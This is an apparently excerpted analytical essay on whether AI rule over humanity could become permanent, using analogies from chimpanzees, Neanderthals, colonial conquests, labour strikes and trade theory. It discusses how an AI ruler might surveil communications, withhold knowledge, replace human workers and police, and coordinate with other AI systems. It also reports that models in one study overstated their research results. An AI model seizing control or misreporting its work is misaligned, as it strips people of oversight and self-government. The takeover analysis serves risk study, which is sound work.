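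Culture is also easier to suppress than genetic change. A ruler cannot stop bacteria from mutating, but it can read people's messages, close their laboratories and arrest the few who know how to build a particular technology. Human governments have tried all of this with mixed success, partly because they never had enough trustworthy people to watch everyone. An AI system could watch everyone itself. Humans might still adapt quickly in places the AI neglected, or before it controlled their communications. Otherwise, their ability to adapt through culture, which is their greatest advantage over elephants, would depend on the AI allowing them to talk to one another.

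## What gave humans power over other species

Culture may also explain how humans came to dominate elephants. Other clever animals don't rule over less clever ones, though they would if intelligence usually brought power. This counts against the second species argument, which attributes human dominance to intelligence and seems to need only one comparison: humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and decide what happens to them.

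### Clever animals without power

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of chimpanzees and leopards, which share forests in Africa. Chimpanzees are surely more intelligent, yet leopards kill them. Chimpanzees sometimes fight back, and researchers in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains watched a group surround a leopard's den and kill a cub. But chimpanzees have never driven leopards out of a forest or reshaped the forest to suit themselves. AI Impacts lists a similar objection, that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them.

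The moths are a weak example, because elephants would gain nothing by dominating them. Chimpanzees would gain a lot from a forest without leopards. Chimpanzees have overwhelmed at least one less intelligent neighbour. At Ngogo in Uganda, they hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the monkeys' numbers fell by almost 90 percent between 1975 and 2007. Even there, the chimpanzees only ate the monkeys and did not pen them, breed them or decide where they could live.

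The LessWrong post suggests that power over other species depends on crossing a threshold. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees would have a good deal of it. With a threshold, extra intelligence adds little power until a species can do some particular thing, just as extra speed does little for a plane on the runway until it can take off. Humans have crossed the threshold that separates them from chimpanzees. It is unclear whether there is another one above humans, and the post's author had seen no reason to be 90 percent confident that there is.

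The AI researcher Yann LeCun points out that the most intelligent humans are not the ones who dominate the rest, but this is weak evidence about the effects of a large gap in intelligence. Humans differ from one another in intelligence far less than they differ from chimpanzees, and a president who is not a genius can hire thousands of clever people.

Intelligence can be a handicap when both sides would lose by fighting. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will beat a rational opponent, who can now only swerve or crash. A commenter on the LessWrong post used this game to argue that "stupid can beat smart". Biologists use a version of it, the Hawk–Dove game, to explain why animals often back down from fights. If a resource is worth *V*, losing a fight does harm *C*,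 and *C* is larger than *V*, the population settles where a fraction *V/C* of the animals always fight. For example, if food is worth 2 and an injury does harm of 10, a fifth of the animals fight for it.

A somewhat more intelligent AI might not win every confrontation with humans. But a threat works only if whoever makes it can do serious damage, and an AI could probably make more convincing commitments than a human government, for instance by letting others inspect its code.

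### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

If humans crossed a threshold, some particular ability must have enabled them to do so. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) looked for that ability in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years from learning to read.

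Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks, such as keeping track of a reward after someone had moved it, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved communicating, learning from others and working out what they wanted. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by similar margins on both kinds of task. The table gives the share of correct responses.

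| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but scored twice as high on the social ones. The gap was by far the widest in copying someone who had shown them how to solve a problem. Herrmann's team concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which let each child absorb what its group already knows.

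The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, argued that the tests were unfair to the apes. The apes sat alone, heard no instructions and had to learn from another species, while the children sat with a parent and learned from a human. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences should have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks too. The apes were also bolder than the children with strangers and new objects, and the one study that compared ape and human demonstrators found no difference. That answers most of the objection, though an ape could be relaxed around people and still learn more readily from another ape.

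The age difference is a more serious limitation. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them, so the tie on physical tasks does not show that adult humans reason about objects no better than chimpanzees. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann's team therefore allowed that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

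*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. The tests may be too crude to separate these animals. Otherwise, monkeys, ravens and apes are surprisingly close in ability, and one would not expect any of them to rule the others.

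### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

Russell's claim that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, which was part of the reply to Kelly, is shakier than it sounds. The best-known evidence comes from a young chimpanzee, Ayumu. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), flashed five numerals on a touch screen and then covered them with white squares, which Ayumu had to touch in numerical order. Even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move around the screen, Ayumu was right about 79 percent of the time. None of nine university students came close. (Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.)

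However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practised and both matched Ayumu. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students, who then did substantially better than Ayumu.

Researchers still disagree about how far chimpanzees' working memory falls short of ours. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) concluded that chimpanzees can hold one to three items in mind and adult humans five to nine. This would put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. Read had originally inferred the chimpanzee figure from how they crack nuts, which is rather indirect evidence. In The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, researchers describe a task in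 which chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already chosen. The best remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

Russell's reply to Kelly holds without the example. But if humans have better working memory as well as better social skills, social learning may not fully explain human power. Read's team also found that working memory seems to have grown in human ancestors as their stone tools became more complex.

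### Knowledge that builds up

Nobody could have invented alone more than a tiny part of what people use every day. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and improves. Without such knowledge, even clever people can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that probably destroyed a substance in the fern that breaks down vitamin B1. The explorers seem to have skipped some of the steps. Although they ate their fill, they wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

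Henrich's 2004 model of cumulative culture shows how a threshold could arise from small differences. Suppose everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people improve on it by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 7 and β is 1, the group improves only if it has more than about 620 learners. A group of 1,000 gains about 0.5 units of skill per generation, while a group of 300 loses about 0.7. If the learners were a little worse at copying, so that α was 10, the group would need more than 12,000. A species that is slightly too poor at copying, or lives in groups that are slightly too small, therefore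 keeps losing its inventions, while a slightly better one accumulates them.

Groups of people have lost technology in this way. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them about forty years later. But the model is probably too simple. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological record doesn't show a consistent link between larger populations and more complex tools.

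Cumulative culture also helps to explain why humans gained most of their power long after their brains reached roughly their present size. Fossils from Morocco show that people had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago, although brains took their modern shape later. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, when the world had perhaps five million people, and writing is about 5,000 years old. Since then human power has grown enormously while human brains have hardly changed. Most of the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees is therefore recent, but the writer David Chapman, whom a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes, overstates this when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Hunters with stone-tipped spears probably helped to exterminate the mammoths, and chimpanzees have never done anything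 like that.

Culture alone could not have closed this gap, as experiments with young chimpanzees show. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home like a child, and she learned to say about four words. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, so from 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught another chimpanzee, Washoe, to sign. She learned about 130 signs, while a five-year-old child knows thousands of words. Absorbing human culture takes a human brain, so culture helps explain how intelligence led to power and is not really a rival explanation. Learning from others and coordinating with them are themselves part of intelligence. Culture's role still affects what to look for in AI, because how well many systems can build on one another's work may matter more than how well one system solves puzzles on its own.

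### Whether AI could repeat the step

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding uses this history to argue that AI will not be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one that can describe the motions of the planets, and from having no cumulative technology to having farms, libraries and power stations. Vinding argues that a leap from nothing to something can happen only once. An AI could improve on humans' knowledge of biology, for example, but it could not match the leap from having no theory of evolution to having one.

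Vinding also quotes Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can think abstractly, so they can use what they know of computing, economics and game theory to reason about minds that are very different from their own and more capable in many ways. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson went further and suggested that enough people with enough time could understand almost anything important.

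People under AI rule could at least study their ruler, which no farmed or endangered animal has ever been able to do. A gorilla cannot find out why the loggers have come or who pays them. But people might not have enough time, and understanding how somebody beats you doesn't always help you to win. A chess player can follow a computer's winning plan once the game is over and still lose the next one.

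Vinding's own example from chess makes this worse. A beginner has a rating of around 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. So the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner, and Vinding infers that there may be less room above humans than people imagine. But the rating formula shows what a gap of that size does to the weaker player:

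E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

E is the share of points the weaker player can expect, and D is the difference in ratings. If D is 700, E is 0.017, or fewer than two points from a hundred games. Real conflicts involve luck and allies, so they would be less one-sided than chess, but a ruler only a little more capable than the best humans could still win almost every time.

Copying skills exactly may also be an entirely new ability, one that humans never gained. People can copy a book exactly, but training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years. An AI system can take minutes to copy everything it has learned. In Henrich's model, perfect copying would reduce α to zero, so even a tiny population would no longer lose its skills. It would also reduce β to zero, because identical copies contain no lucky improvements. Progress would have to come from what each copy learned afterwards, but the copies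 could share that with one another far more fully than people can.

One commenter on the LessWrong post denied that this amounts to a new threshold, arguing that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and that AI could only do it faster. That may be right, but speed alone could be enough. A population of AI researchers working fifty times as fast as humans would do a century of work in two years, except where they had to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover. Humans could keep up only by learning what the AI had discovered, which an AI ruler could refuse to share.

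### Options that ants could not imagine

Hanson's claim that people could understand almost anything important is hard to test, because nobody can give an example of an idea that no human could have. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He tells the story through short memoirs by the humans. In one, they build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers. In another, humans trained to enjoy killing anteaters near the colonies cover much of the land with anteater farms, so that they have anteaters to release beside the ants and kill.

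The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms in advance, because they had no concept of a farm. No one could explain the farms to them afterwards either. If the ants had limited the humans to actions ants can recognise, such as steering an infected ant away from the nest, the humans could not have made the antifungal that would have saved the colony. An AI might similarly have options that people could neither foresee nor understand.

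Hanson's reply to the goldfish comparison also works for ants, because people have abstract concepts and ants don't. Conitzer doubts that such concepts let people understand everything a mind could, because humans appeared only recently and it would be odd if they had already reached that limit. Conitzer also notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. That example is less persuasive than it looks, because people who find quantum physics baffling have used it to build lasers and computer chips.

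Conitzer does not predict that AI will be to humans as humans are to ants, and also considers an AI that is vastly superior to people in some ways, such as speed or engineering, but inferior in others. Conitzer notes that people might face such an AI before anyone could build a true superintelligence. Partial superiority could be enough for lasting rule, since the AI would need only plans that people failed to anticipate, even if people were capable of understanding them.

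### Neanderthals

Cattle, wolves and gorillas are far below the human threshold for accumulating knowledge, which makes them doubtful guides to what would happen to humans. No other living animal builds up technology as people do, though chimpanzees may have the beginnings of a cumulative culture. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia could learn from one another to use a puzzle box that none of them had solved alone in three months. The long record of animals that never recovered from human dominance mostly shows what happens when one side can accumulate knowledge and the other can't. Humans under AI rule would still have that ability, at least until the AI took away the means to use it.

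Neanderthals are a closer match. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, and their brains were as large as ours. They made glue from birch bark, hunted elephants and shaped stone flakes by methods that probably took years to learn. Archaeologists disagree about whether they made art. Any gap between them and *Homo sapiens* was tiny compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

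Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the main spread of *Homo sapiens* into Europe. The two also interbred, mostly between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, according to a 2024 study by Leonardo Iasi and colleagues. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry 1 to 2 percent Neanderthal DNA.

Perhaps *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent than Neanderthals. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the modern human version of one gene, *TKTL1*, produces more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal version does, though nobody knows whether this made people cleverer. But Neanderthals may have died out for other reasons. They lived in small, scattered groups, and in 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues used a model to find that inbreeding and chance could have wiped out populations of that size without any competition.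 Sharp swings in climate may have made things worse.

An earlier meeting between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals is hard to explain by intelligence alone. *Homo sapiens* was living in what is now Israel by about 120,000 years ago but seems to have vanished from there later, and Neanderthals then occupied the area. If *Homo sapiens* had a decisive natural advantage, it should have won that time too. Larger groups, better trade networks or newer tools might explain why it did better the second time.

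Even a slight advantage could have been enough, given time. If two equal populations compete for the same land and one grows 2 percent faster per generation, it will outnumber the other by about 140 to one after 250 generations, or roughly 7,000 years. People living through this would hardly have noticed it. The Neanderthals are therefore evidence against the hope that humans would be safe from an AI only slightly more capable than themselves.

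The Neanderthals are poor evidence about recovery, because as far as anyone knows *Homo sapiens* never ruled them, and no Neanderthals were left to recover. Part of them survived through interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly calls a merger of people and machines probably the best case for humans, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. A merger might well preserve something of humanity, but a small human contribution to a mostly artificial civilisation would not restore humanity's independence, just as having descendants did not restore the Neanderthals'.

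### What "smarter" leaves out

If nobody can say whether intelligence decided the contest with Neanderthals, it is risky to predict one with machines just from the claim that they will be "smarter". Mike Brock (2026) argues in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that people use this word to cover several claims. They observe that a system is better than humans at a task, then call it generally smarter, then assume it can pursue a future of its own choosing, and end up discussing human extinction. Each step needs its own evidence.

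People also mean different things by intelligence. Brock contrasts the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, with Nick Bostrom, who means roughly how well it finds ways to achieve an end. OpenAI's charter sets a target for general AI of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A system that was very good at selling people things they didn't need might do well by a commercial standard even if it was slow to learn new skills. AI Impacts' list includes a more extreme example, the calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic but has no power over people.

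The gorilla comparison shows that a large enough difference in the right abilities can leave the weaker side helpless, but Brock is right that it doesn't show that any machine has those abilities. Brock also argues that software may select actions towards a goal without caring about the outcome. That matters less here, because a system that made and carried out plans well enough could keep people from power without feeling anything, just as a guided missile can hit a target without caring about it.

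Anyone judging whether AI could rule humans permanently would want to know how well it learns from experience, carries out long plans, coordinates with other systems and keeps its own machines running. An AI could score well on a single measure of intelligence and still have a serious weakness in any of these.

### The uneven gap in late 2026

By late 2026 AI had overtaken the best humans on some very hard problems while failing at a lot of ordinary work. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof and several other AI results in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis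 on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

AI research, which is closer to what systems would need in order to improve themselves, was going less smoothly, even at OpenAI, which had proved a famous conjecture. The company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

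Inventing new methods was harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still did not fully solve the task.

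This may be partly because a proof is easy to check, so a system can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. Testing a training method takes slow, expensive experiments, and a good result may be a fluke. Governing people is more like testing a training method, because a ruler can't try a thousand ways of suppressing a rebellion and keep the one that worked.

This unevenness is good evidence that AI systems in late 2026 could not have kept control of humanity for long, but much weaker evidence about later systems. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on the same kind of research tasks had doubled in seven months, from only 23 percent in March. AI systems could also be worse than people at some things and still be far enough ahead in others to keep control. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and far better at climbing trees, but neither ability helps them against someone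 with a rifle.

An AI ruler's weaknesses would help humans only if they made it depend on humans. An AI that could prove any theorem but could not repair a power station would need human engineers, who could work slowly, demand concessions or stop work. Gorillas have never been able to do this to the people who run their park.

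## How conquered peoples recovered, and whether those routes would be open under AI rule

Conquered peoples have often been able to stop work that their rulers depended on, which is one reason so many of them govern themselves today. The conquest comparison uses their record to predict whether AI rule would last. The best argument for it is that humans under AI rule would still have the abilities that conquered peoples used to recover. They could talk to one another, make plans that took years, organise in secret and teach their children that people had once been free. A Pole born in 1850 knew that Poland had once been independent despite never having seen it so, while cattle don't know that their wild ancestors, the aurochs, lived without people.

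*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Conquered peoples found at least five ways to regain theirs: copying their rulers' weapons, withholding their labour, allying with their rulers' rivals, winning over their rulers' own people, and outlasting the institutions that ruled them.

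### Conquest without a gap in intelligence

Conquerors have not needed to be more intelligent than the people they conquered. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, against an Aztec empire of several million people who were as intelligent as the Spaniards. Steel and guns helped him, but in June 1520 the Aztecs still drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege it in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who hated the Aztecs.

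An AI could likewise take power with a modest advantage, good timing and human help. Cortés also moved early, against the orders of the governor of Cuba, partly because another Spaniard might have got there first. An AI system with rivals might similarly strike before it was sure to win, which would give humans a better chance of beating it.

A conqueror's narrow advantage is easier to reverse than a wide one, but the Aztecs' descendants did not reverse Spain's. Mexico became independent in 1821 under leaders who were mostly of Spanish descent, and speakers of Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, never got their state back. In the United States and Australia, too, the colonists' descendants won self-government rather than the conquered peoples. Counting every country that left an empire as a people that recovered therefore makes the conquest comparison look more hopeful than it should.

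The conquest of the Aboriginal Tasmanians is among the clearest cases of a loss that nobody reversed. Several thousand lived on the island when British settlers arrived in 1803. The settlers wanted the grasslands for sheep and had convicts to do the work, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. By 1835 violence and disease had killed most of the population, and the colonial government had moved nearly all the 200 or so survivors it could find to Flinders Island, where most died.

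When Truganini died in 1876, newspapers wrongly called her the last Aboriginal Tasmanian. Other families had survived, many descended from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, and about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. They can vote, sue and campaign, which gives them far more standing than any animal. The state has returned some land since 1995, but they are about 5 percent of the population and have not regained control of the island.

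### Copying the ruler's weapons and methods

In the 1540s Spaniards in southern Chile captured a Mapuche boy named Lautaro, and their commander, Pedro de Valdivia, put him to work with the horses. Lautaro learned to ride and saw how Spanish cavalry fought and how quickly it tired. He escaped, and in 1553 he led the army that killed Valdivia. The Mapuche bred their own horses, and by 1604 they had destroyed or emptied all seven Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. They stayed independent for more than 250 years, until Chile invaded using modern rifles and the telegraph.

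This route requires people to see how the ruler fights, understand it, get the materials and catch up before the ruler adopts new methods. Animals have learned to avoid human weapons, and wolves may recognise traps, but no animal has learned to make either.

Humans under AI rule could understand a good deal of what they saw, but they would have trouble getting the materials to copy it. The Mapuche could breed horses stolen from the Spanish on any good pasture, whereas advanced computer chips come from a few enormous factories that an AI ruler could easily watch. People might instead steal a copy of the AI, since a trained model is a file. But unlike a stolen horse, the copy would have the same goals as the ruler and might side with it, and changing those goals would take expertise and a lot of computing power.

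They also had half a century to catch up, and they later lost to an enemy whose technology had begun to change faster than theirs. An AI ruler that kept improving itself might never give humans that much time.

### Withholding labour

Under apartheid, white South Africans kept political power from the Black majority but depended on Black workers to run their mines and factories. In early 1973 tens of thousands of workers in Durban went on strike, although they had almost no legal way to do so. Employers could not replace them all, and many raised wages. The government legalised Black trade unions in 1979, and these became one of the main forces against apartheid, which ended with the election of 1994. Sanctions and uprisings in the townships mattered too, but a government that did not need Black labour could have ignored the strikes.

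A strike works when the ruler needs the work and can't quickly replace the workers, and the workers can hold out together. An ox can refuse to pull a plough, but it can't organise other oxen to do the same, and its owner can slaughter it for meat. Horses never bargained over their work, and when engines replaced them, they lost any leverage that work could have given them.

Some people doubt that an AI ruler would bargain with humans at all, since humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replied that the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Ants could mend things in narrow gaps or chase other insects off crops, and most households would give them a plate of honey just to leave the kitchen when asked. But even an ant that understood the offer might not remember five minutes later that it had accepted.

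Grace estimated what one of these jobs would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raised the wage to $5, because ants that forage for themselves usually gather more than they eat. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams, about as much as a bread roll. So the ants could clean the floor for around $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. (The estimate leaves out what the customers would think.)

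That obstacle would not stop AI systems from hiring humans, but Grace concedes that humans could eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI systems may one day do everything that people can. Grace thinks people might still be useful for some niche tasks for a while. That work could earn them a living, but an AI ruler would have little to fear from a strike by people it employed only for odd jobs.

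### Why trade might not protect the weaker side

Many economists would answer that a party that is worse at everything can still trade. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain if each makes more of what it is relatively good at, the principle of comparative advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it with two invented countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

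| Country | Hours of work without trade | What it makes with trade | Hours of work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 60 buns and 15 hot dogs | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 hot dogs | 45 |

Freedonia is better at making both foods, but it still saves an hour by trading with Sylvania. If AI systems were in Freedonia's position and humans in Sylvania's, the systems would seem to benefit from keeping people in work.

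Yudkowsky replies that the calculation assumes the Sylvanians will go on existing. They need land and food, and Freedonia might be able to make more with their land than their hot dogs are worth. Similarly, once a horse's work was no longer worth more than its hay, the owner had no economic reason to keep the horse.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the more general point that the countries in Ricardo's model own themselves, so each can refuse a deal that leaves it worse off than not trading. A conqueror can take that choice away. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, it would still have been efficient for each country to do the work it was relatively good at, but the dictator would have decided whether the Portuguese gained anything. This reply holds even if human labour stays valuable. Enslaved people on Caribbean sugar estates did extremely profitable work,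 and the profits went to the planters.

Neither reply shows that a stronger party always gains more by taking than by trading. For more than two centuries, European fur traders in North America bought pelts from Native hunters because that was easier than trapping the animals themselves. Farmers wanted the land and drove many of the same peoples off it. How a stronger party treats a weaker one depends a great deal on whether it wants the weaker party's work or its land.

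Even in an economy where nobody robs anyone, workers could lose their power to strike. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, modelled an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any job given enough computing power. Wages in the model stay above zero, because human work saves computing power that has other uses. Workers as a group even earn at least as much as they did before, unless AI competes with them for something else that is scarce, such as land. But their share of total income can be no larger than

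H / (Q + H)

where Q is the computing power of all the machines and H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second. If replacing each of 8 billion people took that much, H would be 8 × 10^27. Once the machines reached 10^30, workers would receive at most 0.8 percent of all income.

The same figure limits the damage a strike could do, because in this model the economy loses only what the workers were adding. If everyone stopped work, output would fall by less than 1 percent, whereas Restrepo notes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped.

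In Restrepo's model, humans would not keep sole charge of any essential job for long, although Ricardo's theory might suggest that AI systems would leave them one that they could then refuse to do. Computing power keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't, so any essential job that only humans did would hold back the rest of the economy, and it would be profitable to have AI do it too. The work left entirely to people would be work that growth does not need, perhaps including live music and hospitality. Musicians could be richer than they are now, but they would have no way to put pressure on whoever ran essential services such as power stations.

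### Losing leverage without a conquest

Humans could lose this leverage before any AI system tried to rule them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and companies serve people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People could still vote, but their government would have much less reason to listen to them.

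Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could make the political problem worse, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that states funded by oil neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and that governments should therefore pass the new tax before they lose the incentive to. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably. But those citizens have little say in how their rulers govern, which fits the theory. Norway is a better counterexample, because it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government no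 longer needs its citizens' money, at least while the judges, officials and soldiers are still people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide. In reality, people form movements and countermovements. Jedlička thinks even the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

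This is a good reason to doubt that humans would lose power smoothly, and they may well never lose all of it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they could not recover afterwards, because people mostly resist by striking, voting and refusing orders, and they would have lost those powers. They might not even realize that they had anything to recover. The Mapuche knew when the Spaniards had arrived, but people who still had parliaments and elections might take a long time to notice that these no longer had any effect.

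### Allying with the ruler's rivals

The Greeks revolted against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, but by 1827 they were losing. Egyptian troops fighting for the sultan had retaken much of the Peloponnese, and Athens had fallen. That October, British, French and Russian warships destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino. Greece became independent within a few years, although the three powers chose a teenage Bavarian prince as its king.

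A conquered people can recover by allying with its ruler's rivals only if those rivals are strong and the people has something to offer them, even if that is just a chance to weaken the ruler. The people must also be able to make a deal. Wolves have had powerful allies in conservationists, who have fought ranchers over them for decades, but wolves cannot promise them anything in return.

Humans could make such promises to AI systems, but whether any system would want them depends first on whether the ruling systems were divided. Systems built by competing companies or hostile states might have conflicting goals, and one that was losing might welcome human help. But AI systems might settle their disputes more easily than human rulers do, for instance by inspecting each other's code and dividing resources in proportion to their strength.

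The ally would also need to find humans useful. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans because he had few soldiers and no quick way to get more. An AI system that could make thousands of copies of itself would have less use for human recruits, unless people controlled something it lacked, such as a power station or a chip factory.

Even a successful alliance may only replace one ruler with another. Spain rewarded the Tlaxcalans with privileges that most conquered peoples in Mexico never got, including exemption from some taxes, and then ruled them for 300 years. Greece did better partly because its three protectors distrusted one another and none would let another take it. Humans would be safer with several AI allies of roughly equal strength than with one.

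### Persuading the ruler's own people

By 1960 the French army had beaten most of the guerrillas inside Algeria, but people in France were tired of the war and many had come to think it was wrong. In January 1961 about three-quarters of French voters backed self-determination for Algeria. That April a group of generals seized Algiers to prevent it. Conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios telling them to disobey the generals, and enough did that the coup collapsed within days. Algeria became independent in 1962.

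Persuasion worked for the Algerians because they could reach France's voters and soldiers, who could overrule the people who wanted to keep Algeria. Animals have also had human sympathisers but could not argue their own case, and the sympathisers won them protection but never self-rule. Humans under AI rule could argue for themselves, but they would need to find someone who could change the ruler's decision. Kulveit and colleagues note that even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order, and that AI could replace them.

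Humans would then have to appeal to the AI systems themselves and hope that they cared about weaker beings. A reader commenting on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligent systems might care a little about what happens to people. If they did, persuasion might work. Researchers have begun to test how current models treat animals, which are weaker than the models' makers and users.

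Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86 percent of the statements speciesist (discriminating by species) but called only 34 percent morally wrong. They were most tolerant of eating meat and least tolerant of wearing fur, much like people in Western countries.

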